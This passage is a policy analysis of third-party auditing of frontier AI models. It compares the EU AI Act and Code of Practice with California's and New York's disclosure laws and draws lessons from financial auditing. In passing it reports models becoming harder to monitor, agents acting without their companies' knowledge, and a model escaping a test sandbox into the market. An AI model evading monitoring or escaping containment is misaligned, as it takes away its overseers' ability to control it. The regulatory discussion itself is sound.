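Most outside testing in the EU will happen under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it is the usual way to show compliance with the AI Act, and most providers of the most advanced models have signed. Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories commit to having independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test models for systemic risks. These evaluators must have expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and proper information security, and must agree to protect confidential information.

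A developer can skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The second is when it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses risk.

Both exceptions are reasonable, since a minor update may not need a new evaluation and good evaluators are scarce. But the developer is the first to judge whether they apply, and outsiders may lack the information to check that judgement. METR needed redacted information to make a similar judgement about Claude Opus 4.1.

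Under the code, external evaluators are supposed to get "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, and that the code doesn't say when each applies. They suggest the lowest standard for minor updates and the highest for models with a large jump in abilities. That would be sensible, but it is only their proposal. A developer could read the code as allowing the lowest standard every time, so the AI Office will have to say what it expects.

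The code also covers research after a model's release. Signatories agree to give suitable independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of the model, to its chain of thought, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish the criteria for applying and not retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure policy, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

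This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, since it protects against both lawsuits and account closures. But it protects only evaluators whom the company has accepted, so a journalist with an ordinary account is not covered. The exception for similarly safe models also applies.

Under the code, developers send the AI Office a full safety framework and a report on each model, but they publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

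Even the full reports may be hard to check. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that providers still partly define the terms on which the office judges them, including what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices. Developers would have to disclose what they chose but would remain free to choose it. This would make their claims easier to evaluate with little added burden, but it wouldn't show whether the claims were true. An open letter signed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, calls for the EU to be able to verify what providers declare about their computing use and test results.

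The AI Office is also considering whether outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to an online workshop on embedded evaluators in January 2027. The questions include who should grade the evaluators, on what grounds a provider might delay a report, and how to settle disputes over scope. Anthropic and OpenAI have so far answered these questions for themselves. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has gone further by proposing to place the EU's own safety teams in the laboratories.

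### From requests to evaluations

Before August 2026 the Commission, like other outsiders, largely depended on AI companies to grant it access voluntarily. In May, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI had offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on access to its Mythos model.

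The Commission used its new powers within weeks of getting them. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had demanded information from leading developers, without naming them. The date is uncertain because Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August and Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since Mätzler's firm represents AI providers and he writes from direct experience.

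One set of requests covered security, independent external evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data. Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". A company doesn't have to answer a simple request about some AI systems, but for general-purpose models the act allows fines for failing to reply. Mondaq describes the August requests as legally binding.

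All the companies replied, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents: how many there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

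ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, questioned the companies because the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press, even though the companies had filed the incident reports the act requires. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. Anthropic, for example, discovered incidents in July that dated back to April, and a company can't report incidents it doesn't know about.

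In November Virkkunen was still describing investigations as a possible next step, although some news outlets called all this an investigation, and the open letter was urging the Commission to move from requests to evaluations. The Commission calls informal dialogue with providers its "first tool of choice". There is no public sign that anyone has used the power to demand a model's weights.

The act may also be narrower than it looks. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers think the act's research exemption excludes testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This reading is convenient for the Commission, and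 a court might accept it, but it would let the regulator step in only after the damage. The act wouldn't apply to a sandbox with the same flaw if the agents happened not to find it.

Staffing is the other limit. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Apollo is using six people for four months, or 24 person-months of work, to test four claims at OpenAI. If all 40 safety staff did nothing else, they could complete about 20 such projects a year, but they also have to read companies' reports, answer questions and handle the office's complaint and whistleblower tools. The office will almost certainly need outside experts to use Article 92 widely.

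### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have much in common, partly because New York amended its law in 2026 to follow California's more closely. The table compares them with the EU's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Mainly the same large developers |
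| What they publish | Summary of training content; under the code, safety summaries where necessary | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework and model reports similar to California's |
| Who audits | External evaluators whom the developer picks; the Commission or its experts if it uses Article 92 | Nobody has to | Nobody has to |
| What the auditor may see | "Appropriate" access under the code; up to everything employees see under Article 92 | No right of access | No right of access |
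| When duties begin | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | Mainly January 2027 |

Under California's SB 53, a large developer's report must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators took part. The developer can comply by truthfully reporting that none did, so the law requires transparency but not outside access. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must keep the full text for five years and describe and justify what they remove, as far as they can without revealing it.

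California also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, information the EU may struggle to get. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They are confidential and the developer writes them, but they are required even if no model has escaped.

New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York is also creating an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers.

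Other Californian proposals, described here as drafted in 2025, deal with auditors. SB 813 would have the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers that volunteer, and would give certified developers more legal protection if sued. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish a list of them and accept reports of misconduct.

At the federal level, the White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls for internal controls and an outside auditor. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, so it imposes no duties yet.

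### One regulator or many auditors

The best reason for a central regulator is that it can require companies to provide what others can only request. It can also compare information across companies. In the summer of 2026, a single fault in Irregular's test environment affected several developers, each of which could see only its own part. A regulator that received reports from all of them might have noticed the pattern. The Commission's experience shows that this is harder than it sounds, but a private auditor with one client could not do it at all.

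A regulator can fail in ways that are hard to correct. It may be slow. In November, 11 weeks after the date Mätzler gave for the first requests, the AI Office was still analysing the replies. It may keep its findings to itself. It may also come under pressure from politicians, a worry raised by the planned move of senior officials from the US testing centre to the White House. Martino Lena's point about definitions raises another worry, that the regulator may depend too much on the companies' expertise. If the regulator's test is faulty, there may be nobody else with enough access to find out.

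Private auditors would add people and second opinions, but a company that pays for an audit has a strong incentive to look for a lenient auditor. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent assurance of AI, quotes Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN, who says people will always suspect a loss of impartiality in a "pay-for-play business". The company can also influence the standard it is judged against. Rumman Chowdhury tells Fathom that she works with the client "a hundred percent of the time" to define what counts as good, because clear standards don't exist.

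Financial auditing had the first of these problems. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal, and Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and required the lead partner on an audit to step down after five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the board checks a sample of the work.

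Four remedies come up repeatedly for AI: registration, rotation, public reports and auditors whom the regulator appoints. To see how much each might help, suppose a model has a serious fault and five auditors have chances of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of finding it. The company knows which auditors are lenient and picks accordingly.

| Arrangement | Chance that someone finds the fault |
|---|---|
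| The company picks one auditor | 50% |
| Registration excludes the weakest auditor, and the company picks from the rest | 60% |
| The company has to rotate, and alternates between the two weakest | 55% on average |
| The regulator picks one auditor at random | 70% |
| The company picks two auditors | 80% |
| The company picks one, and the regulator picks another at random | 87.5% |

The last two figures assume that the auditors' mistakes are unrelated. If the auditors run the same tests on the same documents, they will tend to miss the same faults. In the worst case, the company's two auditors together would do no better than the stronger one alone, at 60%. A second opinion therefore helps most when the second auditor can choose different methods and ask for different evidence.

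Registration mainly keeps out people who can't do the work. This is useful because clients can't tell who is legitimate, according to Shea Brown of the assurance firm BABL AI, who spoke to Fathom. Registration does little to prevent leniency, because the company can still choose whoever on the list is most lenient.

Rotation helps more than the table suggests, since an auditor who will lose the client anyway has less reason to please it. But an evaluator may need months to learn how a company's systems work, and that knowledge is lost when a new one takes over. Rotating people within the same firm, as Sarbanes-Oxley requires for lead partners, preserves more of it.

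Public reports let others challenge a weak argument, as METR did with Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. But they are a poor way to identify a lenient auditor, because serious faults are rare and each auditor will examine only a few models. If an auditor examines ten models a year and two have a serious fault, missing one could be due to bad luck or leniency. To find out which, somebody has to repeat some of the audits with the same access, which is roughly what the accounting board's inspectors do when they review an audit firm's files.

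Having the regulator appoint auditors most directly addresses their incentive to win work by pleasing the company, though they may try to please the regulator instead. The EU's implementing regulation partly addresses this risk by including an expert's previous appointments by the Commission in the assessment of independence. Publishing the auditor's report, with the regulator deciding on redactions, would make it harder for either of them to hide an unwelcome finding.

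There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, compared with thousands of listed companies, so a regulator could appoint an auditor for every developer instead of checking a sample. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so auditing ten developers would cost at least $10 million a year. That equals the US testing centre's entire budget but is small compared with the fines the Commission can impose. A levy on the developers could pay for the audits.

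Auditors would still need standards to test against. The working paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposes a group of independent researchers within the AI Act's institutions to keep evaluation standards up to date. Two of the group's aims would be reproducibility, so that the same test gives consistent results, and portability, so that different evaluators can run it. Both would let a second auditor check the first one's work, or the regulator's. Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards could do harm in such a fast-changing field, so the standards should set a minimum that auditors are free to exceed.

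The EU already has most of what such an arrangement needs. Developers pick their own external evaluators under the code, and Article 92 lets the Commission appoint others with far more access. The Commission could start by appointing a second evaluator for one widely used model, withholding the first evaluator's report until the second has finished testing, and publishing where the two disagree.
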